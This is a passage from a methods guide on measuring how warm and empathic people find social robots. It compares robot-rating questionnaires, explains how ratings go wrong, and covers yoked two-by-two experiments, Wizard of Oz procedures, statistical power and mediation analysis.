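Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the *Godspeed* questionnaires in 2009 to measure five impressions of a robot, including likeability. The likeability questionnaire has five pairs of opposites: dislike/like, unfriendly/friendly, unkind/kind, unpleasant/pleasant and awful/nice. The user rates the robot from 1 to 5 on each pair, and the researcher averages the five ratings. This takes less than a minute, and there are many earlier results to compare with. *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Weiss and Bartneck, 2015) reports that the series had more than 160 citations by October 2014.

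The Godspeed scale's weakness is how it was developed. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives it 23%, although the entry ticks four of the 13 checks, which would be 31%. The developers did not report a *factor analysis*, a statistical method that finds which items people answer alike, so they had little evidence that the five questionnaires measure five different things. Later work suggests that they overlap. *Measuring the Perceived Social Intelligence of Robots* (Barchard, Lapping-Carr and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis in which likeability correlated at 0.71 with perceived intelligence and at 0.74 with animacy (how alive the robot seems). Godspeed likeability is a reasonable measure of whether people like a robot overall, but a poor measure of whether they think it means well.

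The *Robotic Social Attributes Scale*, or RoSAS, separates warmth from other impressions more carefully. Its developers drew on Godspeed and on the stereotype content model. Users rate how closely each of 18 words fits, from 1 to 9, and the researcher averages the six words for each dimension:

- Warmth: happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional
- Competence: capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable
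- Discomfort: scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful, aggressive

The original instructions are about robots as a category, so an evaluator should reword them to refer to the robot the user has just met.

The HRI Scale Database's entry *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) gives the scale a score of 85%. The scale fails two checks, one of which is whether its words match the developers' own definitions. The developers define warmth as a judgement of intent, as Fiske and colleagues do, but "organic", "feeling" and "emotional" describe something that is alive or has emotions. A plain machine that everyone trusts to mean well could therefore get a low warmth score.

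Later tests of the scale have had mixed results. *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2017) used it after people had handed objects to a robot, and found that the six words in each set grouped together as intended. *Preliminary validation of the European Portuguese version* (Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues) tested a translation on 185 young adults and could keep only 11 of the 18 words, losing "social" and "organic" from warmth. When 85 of these people answered again a few weeks later, the stability of their answers was poor to acceptable. They were rating social robots in general, though, and answers about one particular robot might be steadier. A short form of the scale covers all three dimensions with six adjectives. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026), a study of a robot interview coach, used it alongside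 a psychotherapy questionnaire reworded for robots.

### Questionnaires about empathy

Perceived empathy needs its own questionnaire. The *RoPE scale* (Robot's Perceived Empathy), which Charrier and colleagues published in 2019, has one part on empathic understanding and another on empathic response. Users rate how much they agree with statements such as "the robot cares about my feelings" and "the robot comforts me when I am upset". Some statements are worded negatively, such as "the robot does not understand me", and the researcher reverses those scores before averaging.

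RoPE's statements address felt care more directly than the other questionnaires here do, but the HRI Scale Database's entry, *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)*, gives it a score of only 38%. The developers reported no factor analysis or tests of reliability or validity. The database counts 16 statements, while Hitos-García, Gutiérrez-Vela and colleagues (2026), in *Empatía Percibida en Interacciones Humano-Agente*, count 18 plus four extras. They describe the original validation as preliminary work by experts in cognitive science and robotics, but also mention a later study in which RoPE scores changed when a medical chatbot's replies were changed. Researchers who use RoPE should publish the exact statements and check their reliability on the new data.

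The development of the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, or PETS, is much better documented. *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned interviews with 18 experts into 100 candidate statements, then cut the list to 38 with the help of 12 other experts. Next, 324 people each imagined being the user in one of 18 scenarios, half with an empathic system and half with a purely functional one, and rated the system on all 38 statements. Factor analysis reduced these to 12. Another 396 people each watched one of four short animations. The researchers used the first 200 people to cut the list to ten statements, the next 100 to confirm the result, and the last 96 to compare PETS with other questionnaires.

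Six of the ten statements measure emotional responsiveness and four measure understanding and trust. Both sets are highly consistent. *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely the items of a scale rise and fall together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 for emotional responsiveness and 0.87 for understanding and trust. When 51 people repeated the test 12 weeks later, their total scores correlated at 0.89 with their first ones. Part of that stability probably comes from the animations, because an empathic robot and a bare office application will get very different scores on any day. The same contrast produced a *d* of 2.12 between empathic and functional systems, which doesn't establish that PETS can distinguish between two similar robots.

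PETS also omits a statement that many evaluators would want, "The system cared about me." It was among the candidates, but its link to emotional responsiveness was 0.68, and the researchers kept only statements at 0.75 or above. Evaluators can add it as an extra question if they keep its score out of the PETS total.

The *Perceived Social Intelligence* (PSI) scales from Barchard and colleagues are broader. The 20 scales are free to use, and each has four statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Researchers subtract the scores for negative statements from 6, then average the four scores. A short form takes the best statement from each scale and adds up the 20 scores. To develop the scales, Barchard and colleagues had 296 adults in the United States watch five videos of robots and rate each robot on 120 statements, then kept the best 80. Alpha ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. One scale covers caring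 and another covers recognising human emotions, so researchers can compare the two impressions directly. The statements are about people in general ("cares about others"), so they suit observers better than someone reporting how a robot treated her.

| Questionnaire | Items and answers | Database rating | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godspeed likeability | 5 word pairs, 1–5 | 23% | For overall liking, or to compare with older studies |
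| RoSAS | 18 words, 1–9 | 85% | To separate warmth from competence and discomfort |
| RoPE | 16 or 18 statements, level of agreement | 38% | For detail about feeling understood and comforted |
| PETS | 10 statements, 0–100 | Not listed | To compare the perceived empathy of different systems |
| PSI | 80 statements (20 in the short form), 1–5 | Not listed | For observers' impressions of particular social skills |

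### Scoring one response

Suppose the woman fills in PETS after talking to the kind-voiced robot, which told her she must be exhausted. She rates each statement on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with the statements in random order.

| Emotional responsiveness | Rating | Understanding and trust | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered my mental state | 70 | Understood my goals | 40 |
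| Seemed emotionally intelligent | 65 | Understood my needs | 50 |
| Expressed emotions | 80 | I trusted it | 70 |
| Sympathized with me | 90 | Understood my intentions | 40 |
| Showed interest in me | 85 | | |
| Supported me in coping | 60 | | |
| **Average** | **75** | **Average** | **50** |

The total weights each average by its share of the ten statements:

PETS = 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50 = 65

Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest comparing scores with those of their four animations. The two empathic companions averaged 75.5 and 60.6, and the two functional applications 33.0 and 16.3, so 65 is a fairly good score. Their published averages for understanding and trust must be multiplied by 1.5 before any comparison, because otherwise they don't fit the published totals. It looks as if someone added up four ratings and divided by six. The correction raises the better companion's average from 49.7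 to about 75, well above the woman's 50.

She gave the robot 70 for considering her mental state, although it logged "exhausted" and she wrote "ashamed" in her private note. She filled in the form correctly, because the form measures what she believes about the robot and she can't see its log.

A person's belief that the robot understood her depends on its accuracy only when it says something she can check. If it tells her that she is ashamed because her colleagues were watching, she knows at once whether it is right. "That sounds really hard" fits almost any bad day, so it can make her feel understood even if the robot has inferred nothing. She may not feel understood at all if the robot correctly infers shame but tactfully keeps quiet. Ratings of "the robot understood me" therefore can't replace an accuracy score, however reliable the questionnaire is.

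The PSI results illustrate how loosely people's belief in a robot's empathy is tied to its actual abilities. The 296 viewers rated how well each robot recognised human emotions, but nobody measured whether the robots recognised any. These ratings correlated at 0.76 with ratings of caring. The two robots that spoke scored highest on both scales, although one of them was shown asking a woman to lie for it throughout its video.

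### Warmth without a user to respond to

Perceived warmth can rise even when the robot has no user to read. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban, May 2026) studied Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot with a moving head and antennae but no facial expressions. Online, 100 people were shown ten clips of about ten seconds each, in which the robot used movement and sound to express five positive and five negative emotions, one per clip. The viewers named the emotion, rated how positive and how intense it looked, and rated the robot on words such as "warm" from 1 to 7.

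Viewers rated the robot 0.60 points warmer on average when it expressed a positive emotion (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.73). The warmth ratings had a standard deviation of 1.57, so the effect was about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap between the extremes was much larger, from 2.29 for anger to 5.20 for amusement. The average gap was smaller partly because viewers misread some expressions, and only about a third of them rated the displays of love and pleasure as positive. How positive a display looked to the viewer mattered more, and correlated with warmth at 0.57. Each extra 10 points of apparent positivity, on a scale of 0 to 100, went with 0.32 points of extra warmth.

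The viewers had told the robot nothing and all saw the same recordings, so the warmth they perceived came from the robot's display, not from any inference about them. Rogel and colleagues explain that people use emotional expressions to work out what someone intends, and a cheerful robot looks as if it means well. A developer could raise a robot's warmth ratings by making it chirp and perk up its antennae more often, without changing how accurate its inferences about users are.

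Cheerfulness won't always have this effect. The clips had no context, and a robot that giggled after the woman described her humiliation might seem cruel. The warmth rating relied on a single word, but the average of four words (warm, likeable, trustworthy and friendly) rose by a similar 0.50 points. Positive expressions made no significant difference to how alive or natural the robot seemed, so viewers weren't just rating everything higher.

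### How ratings go wrong

High correlations between supposedly different traits are the usual sign of a halo effect, though they can also arise because some robots really are better at everything. A clearer sign is a change in a rating that the robot's behaviour should not have affected. Barchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Nao demonstrated that it knew an experimenter held a false belief. People then gave it higher ratings for understanding thoughts, which makes sense, but also for recognising individuals. An evaluator can include an irrelevant trait like this and be suspicious if its rating rises as much as perceived empathy. Asking about specific things the robot did also helps. The halo rarely extends to every trait. For example, viewers of the PSI videos rated a shoplifting Nao as more socially competent than two of the other robots, but ruder than all the others.

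Politeness is a separate problem, because people don't like to criticise a robot in front of the person who built it. This may have raised the lab members' ratings of the Nao. In the data, scores cluster near the top of the scale, while written comments are lukewarm. Letting people answer alone on a tablet helps, as does having someone with no stake in the robot run the session.

Some people also agree with almost any statement. RoPE can be used to identify them, because they will agree both that the robot understands them and that it doesn't. Fourteen of the 20 PSI scales include a reversed statement for the same reason. All ten PETS statements are positive, and Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise scores.

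Novelty can make ratings drift from one session to the next even though the robot hasn't changed. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of remotely operated robots, RoSAS ratings of warmth and discomfort both fell after each interaction. The researchers attributed the fall in warmth to the task, which was simply picking things up and putting them down, but the result is still a reason not to rely on one early rating. An evaluator can give people a practice session before the first rating that counts, then repeat the questionnaire over several weeks. Evaluators also need to report dropouts, because if the people who dislike the robot leave, its average rating will rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

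Much of the evidence behind these questionnaires comes from recordings or imagined scenarios. Someone watching a clip can judge whether a robot seems kind, but the robot hasn't comforted them. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* lists other differences between simulated and physical robots, such as that nobody can touch a simulated one, and warns that they can limit how far results carry over. To check for this problem, researchers have to run at least part of the study in person and see whether live ratings differ from video ratings of the same behaviour or rank the robots differently. Schmidmaier and colleagues list the lack of live interaction as a limitation of PETS.

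A complete validated scale is usually better than a single homemade question such as "How caring was the robot?", even though it takes a minute longer. With only one item, a careless answer or an unusual reading of the question directly affects the result, and the researcher can't calculate alpha to see how consistent the answers are. But a high alpha only means that people answered the items alike, which a strong halo effect will also produce.

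Children and older adults may read the items differently from the people in the validation studies. The PETS samples had average ages in the thirties, and everyone in the Portuguese RoSAS sample was between 18 and 35. A six-year-old may take "happy" as a fact about the robot, and an 80-year-old may struggle with a 101-point slider. Hitos-García and colleagues point out that long questionnaires can overload older adults, and propose CEPRS, a questionnaire designed for them. These problems show up as identical answers to every item, contradictory answers to reversed statements, or a lower alpha in one age group. Before the study, it is worth asking a few people from the group to explain each item in their own words. Reading the items aloud and using fewer of them may also help.

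Language can have a similar effect. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, found that Chinese participants rated empathic behaviour much as other participants did but gave non-empathic behaviour substantially higher scores. A cold robot could therefore score higher on empathy in China than in Germany because people use the scale differently. Comparing two robots within each language group avoids most of this problem.

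### What people do

Since ratings are easy to sway, researchers also look at behaviour, most commonly *self-disclosure*, or how much personal information someone reveals. A researcher can count the words a user says about personal matters, or have trained raters grade how intimate each statement is. A woman who tells a robot about a humiliating experience probably doesn't expect it to mock her, so disclosure is some evidence of trust. Disclosure also depends on how many personal questions the robot asks, so robots being compared should ask the same ones.

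People may also confide in a robot because it doesn't care. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite research in which users valued a chatbot's anonymity because it made opening up easier. Disclosure could therefore rise without people feeling more cared for. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) treats disclosure and PETS scores as separate outcomes, and *A Robot That Listens* (2025), a study of disclosure and engagement, also gave participants PETS and two measures of closeness. Collecting both disclosure data and participants' ratings lets a researcher check whether they are correlated.

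Return visits are more convincing if people are free to stay away. If someone keeps starting conversations with a robot during its two months in her home, even when she needs nothing done, she evidently gets something from them. She may also return out of habit or loneliness, or because the robot reminds her to take her tablets, so the log should separate chats from errands. A stated wish to see a robot again is weaker evidence. In the PSI study, viewers' wish for more contact correlated at 0.55 with their ratings of caring and at 0.42 with their ratings of emotion recognition, but the same people gave all the ratings, so a halo effect could account for much of both correlations.

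Time spent with a robot is easy to log but hard to interpret. A conversation may run long because the user is enjoying it, because the robot is slow to reply, or because she had to explain the same thing three times. Researchers can exclude the delays by counting only her speaking time, and they can find the repetition by reading the transcript. How a conversation ends may be more informative than its length. The participant who told the Nao that they didn't want to talk to it any more made their feelings fairly clear, but a timer would have recorded only a few more minutes of use.

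## Designing a study that tells the two apart

An evaluator who measures accuracy, perceived empathy and an outcome in the same users can see which of them are correlated. To find out whether accuracy or perceived empathy improves the outcome, the evaluator has to vary one while holding the other constant, and the usual experiment on empathic robots doesn't do that. For example, Leite, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2010) had 40 participants play chess against each other while a robot behaved empathically towards one player and neutrally towards the other. The players it treated empathically rated it higher as a companion.

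A robot that switches from neutral to empathic usually changes several things at once. It starts to estimate what the person feels, chooses kinder words, becomes more expressive and pays the person more attention. Any of these changes could raise its ratings or improve an outcome such as learning. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, advise researchers to find a fair baseline, because reviewers often reject studies that only compare a new design with a "strawman". A robot that neither estimates its user's feelings nor speaks kindly is a weak baseline for an empathic one.

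### Four robots instead of two

A better design is the *two-by-two experiment*, which varies two things independently and so needs four versions of the robot.

| | Responds to another user's state | Responds to this user's state |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral manner** | Neither warm nor accurate | Like the flat-voiced robot in the kitchen |
| **Warm manner** | Like the kind-voiced robot in the kitchen | Both warm and accurate |

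The usual experiment only compares a robot that reads emotions accurately and seems warm with one that does neither. It leaves out the two conditions that would help tell these qualities apart, in which the robot has one without the other.

Suppose the robot coaches people through ten logic problems, with a fixed time for each. It keeps estimating whether the user is stuck, frustrated or doing fine. It gives a hint if she is stuck, suggests starting from a simpler case if she is frustrated, and stays quiet if she is doing fine. The evaluator writes two versions of each piece of help, one in a neutral tone and one in a friendly tone with some encouragement. Both have the same content and about the same number of words.

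The warm phrases have to suit any state. "I'm glad we're doing this together" is safe, but "I can see this is frustrating" states an inference, so it would make the warm robot's mistakes more obvious than the neutral robot's. A language model that receives the transcript can also spoil the design, because it may adjust its reply to the user's frustration even in the condition where the robot is supposed to be responding to someone else's state. Prewritten lines avoid this, as does a model that receives only the problem number and the state it should respond to.

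### The yoked control

In a *yoked control*, the robot reacts to another participant's state. The evaluator pairs each user in this condition with an earlier user whose state the robot estimated, and the software replays those estimates problem by problem. If the robot gave the earlier user six hints and then left her alone for the last two problems, it does the same for the present user, whatever he feels. Both users get the same amount and style of help, so the only difference is how well the help fits the user's state.

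Yoking the robot's behaviour, like shuffling the users when scoring accuracy, controls for what users have in common. If nearly everyone gets stuck on problem 7, a yoked robot will still give plenty of useful hints there, so any advantage of the robot that reads its own user must come from reading the individual.

Experiments with the Rapport Agent provide a precedent. This on-screen character listens to someone telling a story, and nods or shifts posture in response to the speaker's voice and head movements. *Can virtual humans be more engaging than real ones?* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) compared it with an unresponsive character that followed a random script. People talked to the responsive character for about 190 seconds and the unresponsive one for 94 seconds, and they stumbled over their words less often with the responsive one. Their own reports of rapport did not differ significantly.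 But the random script contained no nods or head shakes, so the speakers may have reacted to the nods rather than their timing.

Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, solved this problem with yoking. Twenty-four people told a story to the responsive character, and another 24 told it to a character that replayed the feedback recorded for a previous speaker. The recording restarted if the new speaker talked for longer. All of them believed the character was showing the movements of a human listener across the room, and when asked afterwards about any suspicions, nobody said they thought the listener was a confederate.

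Speakers rated their rapport with the two characters almost the same, at 5.04 for the responsive character and 4.79 for the yoked one on a scale from 0 to 8. But the speech measures differed, at least in 12 matched pairs of speakers who had received the same feedback. Those with the yoked character used 6.1 fillers such as "um" per minute, compared with 3.8 for those with the responsive character. Gratch and colleagues concluded that the timing of feedback matters as well as its frequency.

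The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. In the full groups of 24, the rates (6.1 and 5.7) did not differ significantly. The larger gap appeared on one of many measures in a randomly chosen subsample. In the earlier study, people also said more to the responsive character, which the researchers took as a sign of engagement, but in the 12 pairs they said more to the yoked one (459 words against 299). The study is more useful as a model for building a control condition than as proof that contingency works. The Rapport Agent also did not infer users' feelings, so a study of empathic accuracy has to yoke the robot's estimates of the user's state, as the coaching example does.

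Random behaviour is a simpler control. Jensen, in *Effects of contingent robot response to the situatedness of human-robot interactions*, had people teach a small humanoid robot to build English sentences while it followed their gaze, nodded in response to them, or looked around at random. But the researcher has to check separately that the random robot moves as much and in the same style as the robot in the other conditions.

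In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a commentary on Hoffman and Zhao's primer, Fischer objects that a narrow focus on controlled experiments draws attention away from how context changes the meaning of a social signal. The objection has some force here, because a nod at the end of a sentence encourages a speaker, but the same nod mid-sentence may look impatient. Badly timed help from a yoked robot can therefore do harm, which would exaggerate the benefit of accuracy. An evaluator who can recruit more people could add a third setting, in which the robot acts on the average user's state at each problem. This would show how well the robot does with general knowledge alone, without the odd behaviour that yoking can produce.

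### Putting a person behind the robot

If the software reads people badly, the experiment can't show whether accuracy would help. A *Wizard of Oz* study avoids this problem by having a hidden person, the wizard, operate the robot or part of it. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 such experiments published between 2001 and 2011. About 91% limited what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise. Only 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand, and 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors.

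A study of accuracy depends crucially on what the wizard can recognise. A wizard who sees the user's face clearly and hears every word contributes human understanding that the finished robot may never have. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) used what it calls a "restricted-perception" approach, in which an experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies from a fixed script. A fixed script limits what the robot can say, but the wizard may still perceive far more than the robot would. To test a realistic robot, the evaluator should give the wizard only the information that the robot's sensors and software can supply. To test whether accuracy could help in principle, the evaluator can use a well-informed wizard, as long as the report makes that clear.

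The wizard may also know what the researchers hope to find. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of robots that offer people gifts, the only wizard was the main researcher. He followed a detailed script and had practised in a pilot study, but he had to trigger each behaviour as fast as a person would perform it, and a script can't fully control timing.

In the two-by-two design, the wizard labels every user's state in the same way, and the software determines whether the robot acts on that label or on one from the yoked partner. As long as the wizard can't see or hear the robot's response, they don't know which condition the user is in and can't favour one over another.

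The published report should say who the wizard was, what they could see and hear, what choices they had, how they trained and how often they made mistakes. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) lists such details in a table based on Riek's guidelines, including one robot malfunction after which the researchers repeated the experiment. In a study of empathy, researchers should also score the accuracy of the wizard's labels against the users' own reports, since a wizard can misread people too.

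### Checking that each factor worked

A *manipulation check* tests whether the experiment changed what it was meant to change. Hoffman and Zhao point out that without one, a researcher who finds no effect can't tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the manipulation failed. The two-by-two design needs a check for each factor.

To check accuracy, the evaluator compares the states the robot acted on with the user's own reports, scoring them like any other inference. Scores should be clearly higher when the robot responds to its own user. If they aren't, the robot reads people badly or the users all felt much the same, and the experiment can't be used to measure the value of accuracy. Scores should also be similar for the warm and neutral versions. People may talk more freely to a warm robot and so become easier to read. If that happens, warmth has raised accuracy and the two factors are no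 longer separate.

People who don't know the study's purpose can rate recordings of the robot's lines for warmth, or users can fill in the warmth items of RoSAS. The warm versions should score higher. As a third check, the log should contain equal numbers of hints, words and gestures for each yoked pair.

Researchers can also reveal their expectations without meaning to. Ideally, the computer assigns the condition at random and the person who greets the user never learns which it was. If somebody has to know, Hoffman and Zhao suggest that this person deliver the manipulation and then hand over to a colleague who doesn't know. Users shouldn't know the condition either, so some will believe the robot is reading their emotions when it isn't. Researchers have to explain this afterwards and shouldn't use a yoked robot with anyone who needs real support.

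The main outcome should have its own measure, separate from the perceived-empathy questionnaire, because a halo effect could otherwise make the two correlate even if the robot did nothing for the user. Software can count solved problems, and in other settings a rater who doesn't know which condition the user was in could score a test, or researchers could take physical measurements, as the study with older adults did with saliva samples and heart rate.

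### A worked example with invented numbers

The following results are invented. Users rate the robot's perceived empathy from 1 to 7, and the software records how many problems they solve.

| Robot | Perceived empathy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, yoked | 3.0 | 40% |
| Neutral, own state | 3.4 | 60% |
| Warm, yoked | 5.0 | 42% |
| Warm, own state | 5.4 | 62% |

To find the effect of warmth, subtract the average of the two neutral robots from the average of the two warm ones. To find the effect of accuracy, subtract the average of the two yoked robots from the average of the two that respond to their own user:

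| Effect | On perceived empathy | On problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 5.2 − 3.2 = 2.0 points | 52 − 50 = 2 percentage points |
| Accuracy | 4.4 − 4.0 = 0.4 points | 61 − 41 = 20 percentage points |

Users' ratings of the robot depend mostly on its warmth, while the share of problems they solve depends mostly on its accuracy. A company that collected only ratings would choose the warm, yoked robot over the neutral, accurate one, because the warm robot scores 1.6 points higher. Its users would then solve 42% of the problems instead of 60%.

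Nearly all of the improvement in problem-solving came from a factor that barely affected how understood people felt. The usual experiment could not show this, because it would compare only the neutral, yoked robot with the warm one that reads its user. Perceived empathy would rise from 3.0 to 5.4 and problems solved from 40% to 62%, and researchers would naturally conclude that people do better when they feel understood.

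In this example, accuracy raises ratings by the same amount whether the robot is warm or neutral. Real results may include an *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. For instance, a warm robot that misreads people might annoy them more than a neutral one that makes the same mistakes. Accuracy would then raise the warm robot's ratings more than the neutral robot's, and a single average effect would hide this difference.

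### How many people to recruit

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level, which means they accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. Hoffman and Zhao calculate that a study needs 64 people in each of two groups to meet these targets for a medium difference (a *d* of 0.5). With 15 in each group, a common size in robot studies, the power is only 26%.

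In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) found that only five of 68 papers reporting experiments at two robotics conferences mentioned a power analysis. They warn that even significant results from small studies can mislead, because an effect often has to look larger than it is to reach significance.

The two-by-two design uses people efficiently, since every participant counts towards both the warmth and the accuracy comparison. With 128 people, 32 per robot, each comparison has 64 people on each side. An interaction is a difference between two differences and has twice the standard error of either main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times the sample.

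In the example, suppose the standard deviation of problems solved is 25 percentage points. The 20-point effect of accuracy is then a *d* of 0.8, which takes about 52 people in total to detect. The 2-point effect of warmth is a *d* of 0.08, which takes about 4,900. A study with 128 people would almost certainly find no significant effect of warmth on problem-solving, but that wouldn't prove the effect was zero. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −7 to +11 points, which excludes an effect as large as that of accuracy but includes a modest benefit or harm.

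An evaluator who wants to know whether a measure *correlates* with outcomes across users needs a different calculation:

people needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a correlation of 0.32, *z* is 0.332 and the required sample is about 74 people. For a correlation of 0.08, it is about 1,220, because detecting a correlation a quarter of the size requires roughly 16 times the sample.

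If perceived empathy truly correlates with outcomes at 0.32 and accuracy at 0.08, a study of 74 people will usually find the first correlation but has only about a 10% chance of finding the second. Reporting that one was significant and the other wasn't would make accuracy look unrelated to outcomes, even though the study was too small to reliably detect such a weak correlation. Researchers should report both correlations with confidence intervals and test the difference between them. They should also fix the sample size in advance. Hoffman and Zhao call it unacceptable to look at the results and then add people until something becomes significant, because this makes false positives much more likely.

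### Measuring the same person several times

A study can need fewer people if each person meets more than one version of the robot. Some people solve most problems with any robot, and comparing each person with herself removes that difference. But people also get tired, get better at the task or lose interest in the robot, so the evaluator has to randomise the order of the versions and check whether it affected the results. Warmth is hard to vary this way, because a neutral robot may seem colder to someone who has just met a warm one. A sensible compromise is to give each person either a warm or a neutral robot throughout, and to vary between sessions whether it responds to her own state or a yoked partner's.

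Repeated measurements from one person are not independent. If 50 people each attempt ten problems, there are 500 results, but someone who solves the first nine will probably solve the tenth. The effective sample size for comparing warm with neutral robots, when each person meets only one of them, is:

total results ÷ (1 + (results per person − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the 500 results carry as much information as 500 ÷ 3.7, or about 135, independent ones. An analysis that treated all 500 as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty.

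A *multilevel model* handles this by estimating each person's general level along with the effects of the robot:

result = *b₀* + *b₁* × own state + *b₂* × warm + *b₃* × (own state × warm) + person + yoked pair + error

"Own state" and "warm" are each 1 or 0, and the weight *b₃* is the interaction. The person term is how far someone's results tend to be above or below the average. The model includes a pair term because yoked partners received the same help, so their results may be alike. If results are only solved or unsolved, the analyst would normally use a version of the model that predicts the odds of success.

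If users also rate the robot after each session, the analyst can enter each person's average rating and her deviation from that average in each session as separate variables in the model. This separates two relationships that a simple correlation mixes together. People who generally rate the robot as understanding may solve more problems than people who don't, and the same person may solve more in sessions where she feels better understood than usual. The second relationship can't come from some people being generous raters, although it could still come from a person's mood that day.

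### What mediation analysis cannot prove

Researchers often also want to show why a robot helped, for example that its warmth made people feel understood, which in turn helped them. *Mediation analysis* estimates this indirect effect by multiplying the effect of the robot's warmth on perceived empathy by the association between perceived empathy and the outcome among people who met the same kind of robot.

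In the invented example, warmth raises perceived empathy by 2.0 points. Suppose that among users of the same robot, each extra point of perceived empathy goes with 5 more percentage points of problems solved. The analysis then implies that warmth added 2.0 × 5 = 10 percentage points *through* perceived empathy. Since the total effect of warmth was only 2 percentage points, the analysis also implies that warmth took away 8 percentage points in some other way, perhaps by distracting people.

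It is at least as likely, though, that people who were solving the problems felt pleased and so rated the robot generously, in which case felt empathy did not produce the 10 points. Asking for the ratings before the problems begin would rule out this explanation, but confident people might still both solve more problems and rate robots more kindly. The experiment assigned warmth at random but not feeling understood, so the link between feeling understood and solving problems is only a correlation.

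To read the result as cause and effect, the researcher has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both perceived empathy and the outcome among people in the same condition. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) show in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that researchers cannot use the data to judge whether this assumption is credible. Their sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn the result. It covers influences that existed before the experiment, such as a user's confidence, but not those the robot causes. For example, a well-timed hint from the robot might relieve a user's frustration, and that relief could improve both her rating of the robot's empathy and her next attempt.

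Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto call the usual approach a "single-experiment design" and propose other experiments for studying causal mechanisms. The most direct way to test whether feeling understood helps is to change that feeling and see whether the outcome changes too. The warmth factor partly does this, since it raises perceived empathy without changing accuracy. If problem-solving barely changes, as in the example, making people feel understood through a warmer manner is probably not a good way to help them solve problems. However, a distraction may have cancelled out a real benefit of feeling understood. Separating the two would take another experiment in which the robot is equally friendly to everyone but gives some people more reason than others to believe that it understands them.

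## How accuracy and warmth affect people's impressions of robots

*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) reports an early experiment in which Cramer and colleagues showed 133 people videos of a robot responding with accurate or inaccurate empathy to someone else's good or bad moments. Most later experiments compared a robot that adapts to people's feelings with a neutral one, so their results are harder to attribute to accuracy.

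### Cheerful at the wrong moment

*Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (Gena, Manini and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a robot collaborated with a person in an online game. The robot was an iCat, a desktop model with a cat-like face and a synthetic, female-sounding voice. Each viewer saw one of six versions of the interaction. Things went either well or badly for the player, and the robot's reaction matched the player's feelings, was neutral, or contradicted them.

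Viewers trusted the robot less when its reaction contradicted the player's feelings. But when things went badly, they rated its empathic ability higher if it reacted as though things were going well. So the same mistake apparently lowered trust in the robot while making it seem more empathic.

The wording of the questionnaire may explain much of this. *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (Cramer, 2010), a doctoral thesis, lists the statements that viewers rated. The statements on empathic ability said that the robot was patient with the player, cared for them, showed interest in them and tried to keep them from worrying. A robot that responded cheerfully to a player's bad luck could score well on all four, even with a viewer who saw that it had misjudged the mood. Whether its remarks fitted the player's feelings was a separate question. One of the two trust questionnaires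 measured whether viewers found the robot reliable and good at its task, which a misjudged reaction would put in doubt.

Accuracy was also confounded with cheerfulness. The inaccurate robot was cheerful when things went badly and presumably gloomy when things went well. Rogel and colleagues found that cheerful displays make a robot seem warmer even to people it isn't responding to, so the viewers may have given higher ratings to whichever robot looked happy. If so, the accurate robot should have seemed more empathic in the good situations, where it looked happy. The questionnaire explanation predicts a smaller difference there, because a player who is doing well has no worries to relieve.

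The viewers were also only onlookers, and the player might have found the cheerfulness irritating. The result could be partly chance, since only about 22 people saw each version, and a comparison between two groups of that size has less than 40% power to detect a medium difference. The experiment is weak evidence that people prefer to be misread, but it is a good reason to ask people about accuracy and caring separately.

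### Matching a student's emotions

In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, published in September 2025, 42 university students each talked in person to a Nao robot for 15 to 20 minutes about exams, sleep and caffeine. For 27 of them, software transcribed each answer, translated it into English and looked for an emotion in the words. Nao then said whichever of eight versions of its next line suited that emotion, and its eyes changed colour to match, such as blue for sadness. The other 15 students heard neutral lines from a Nao with its eye lights off.

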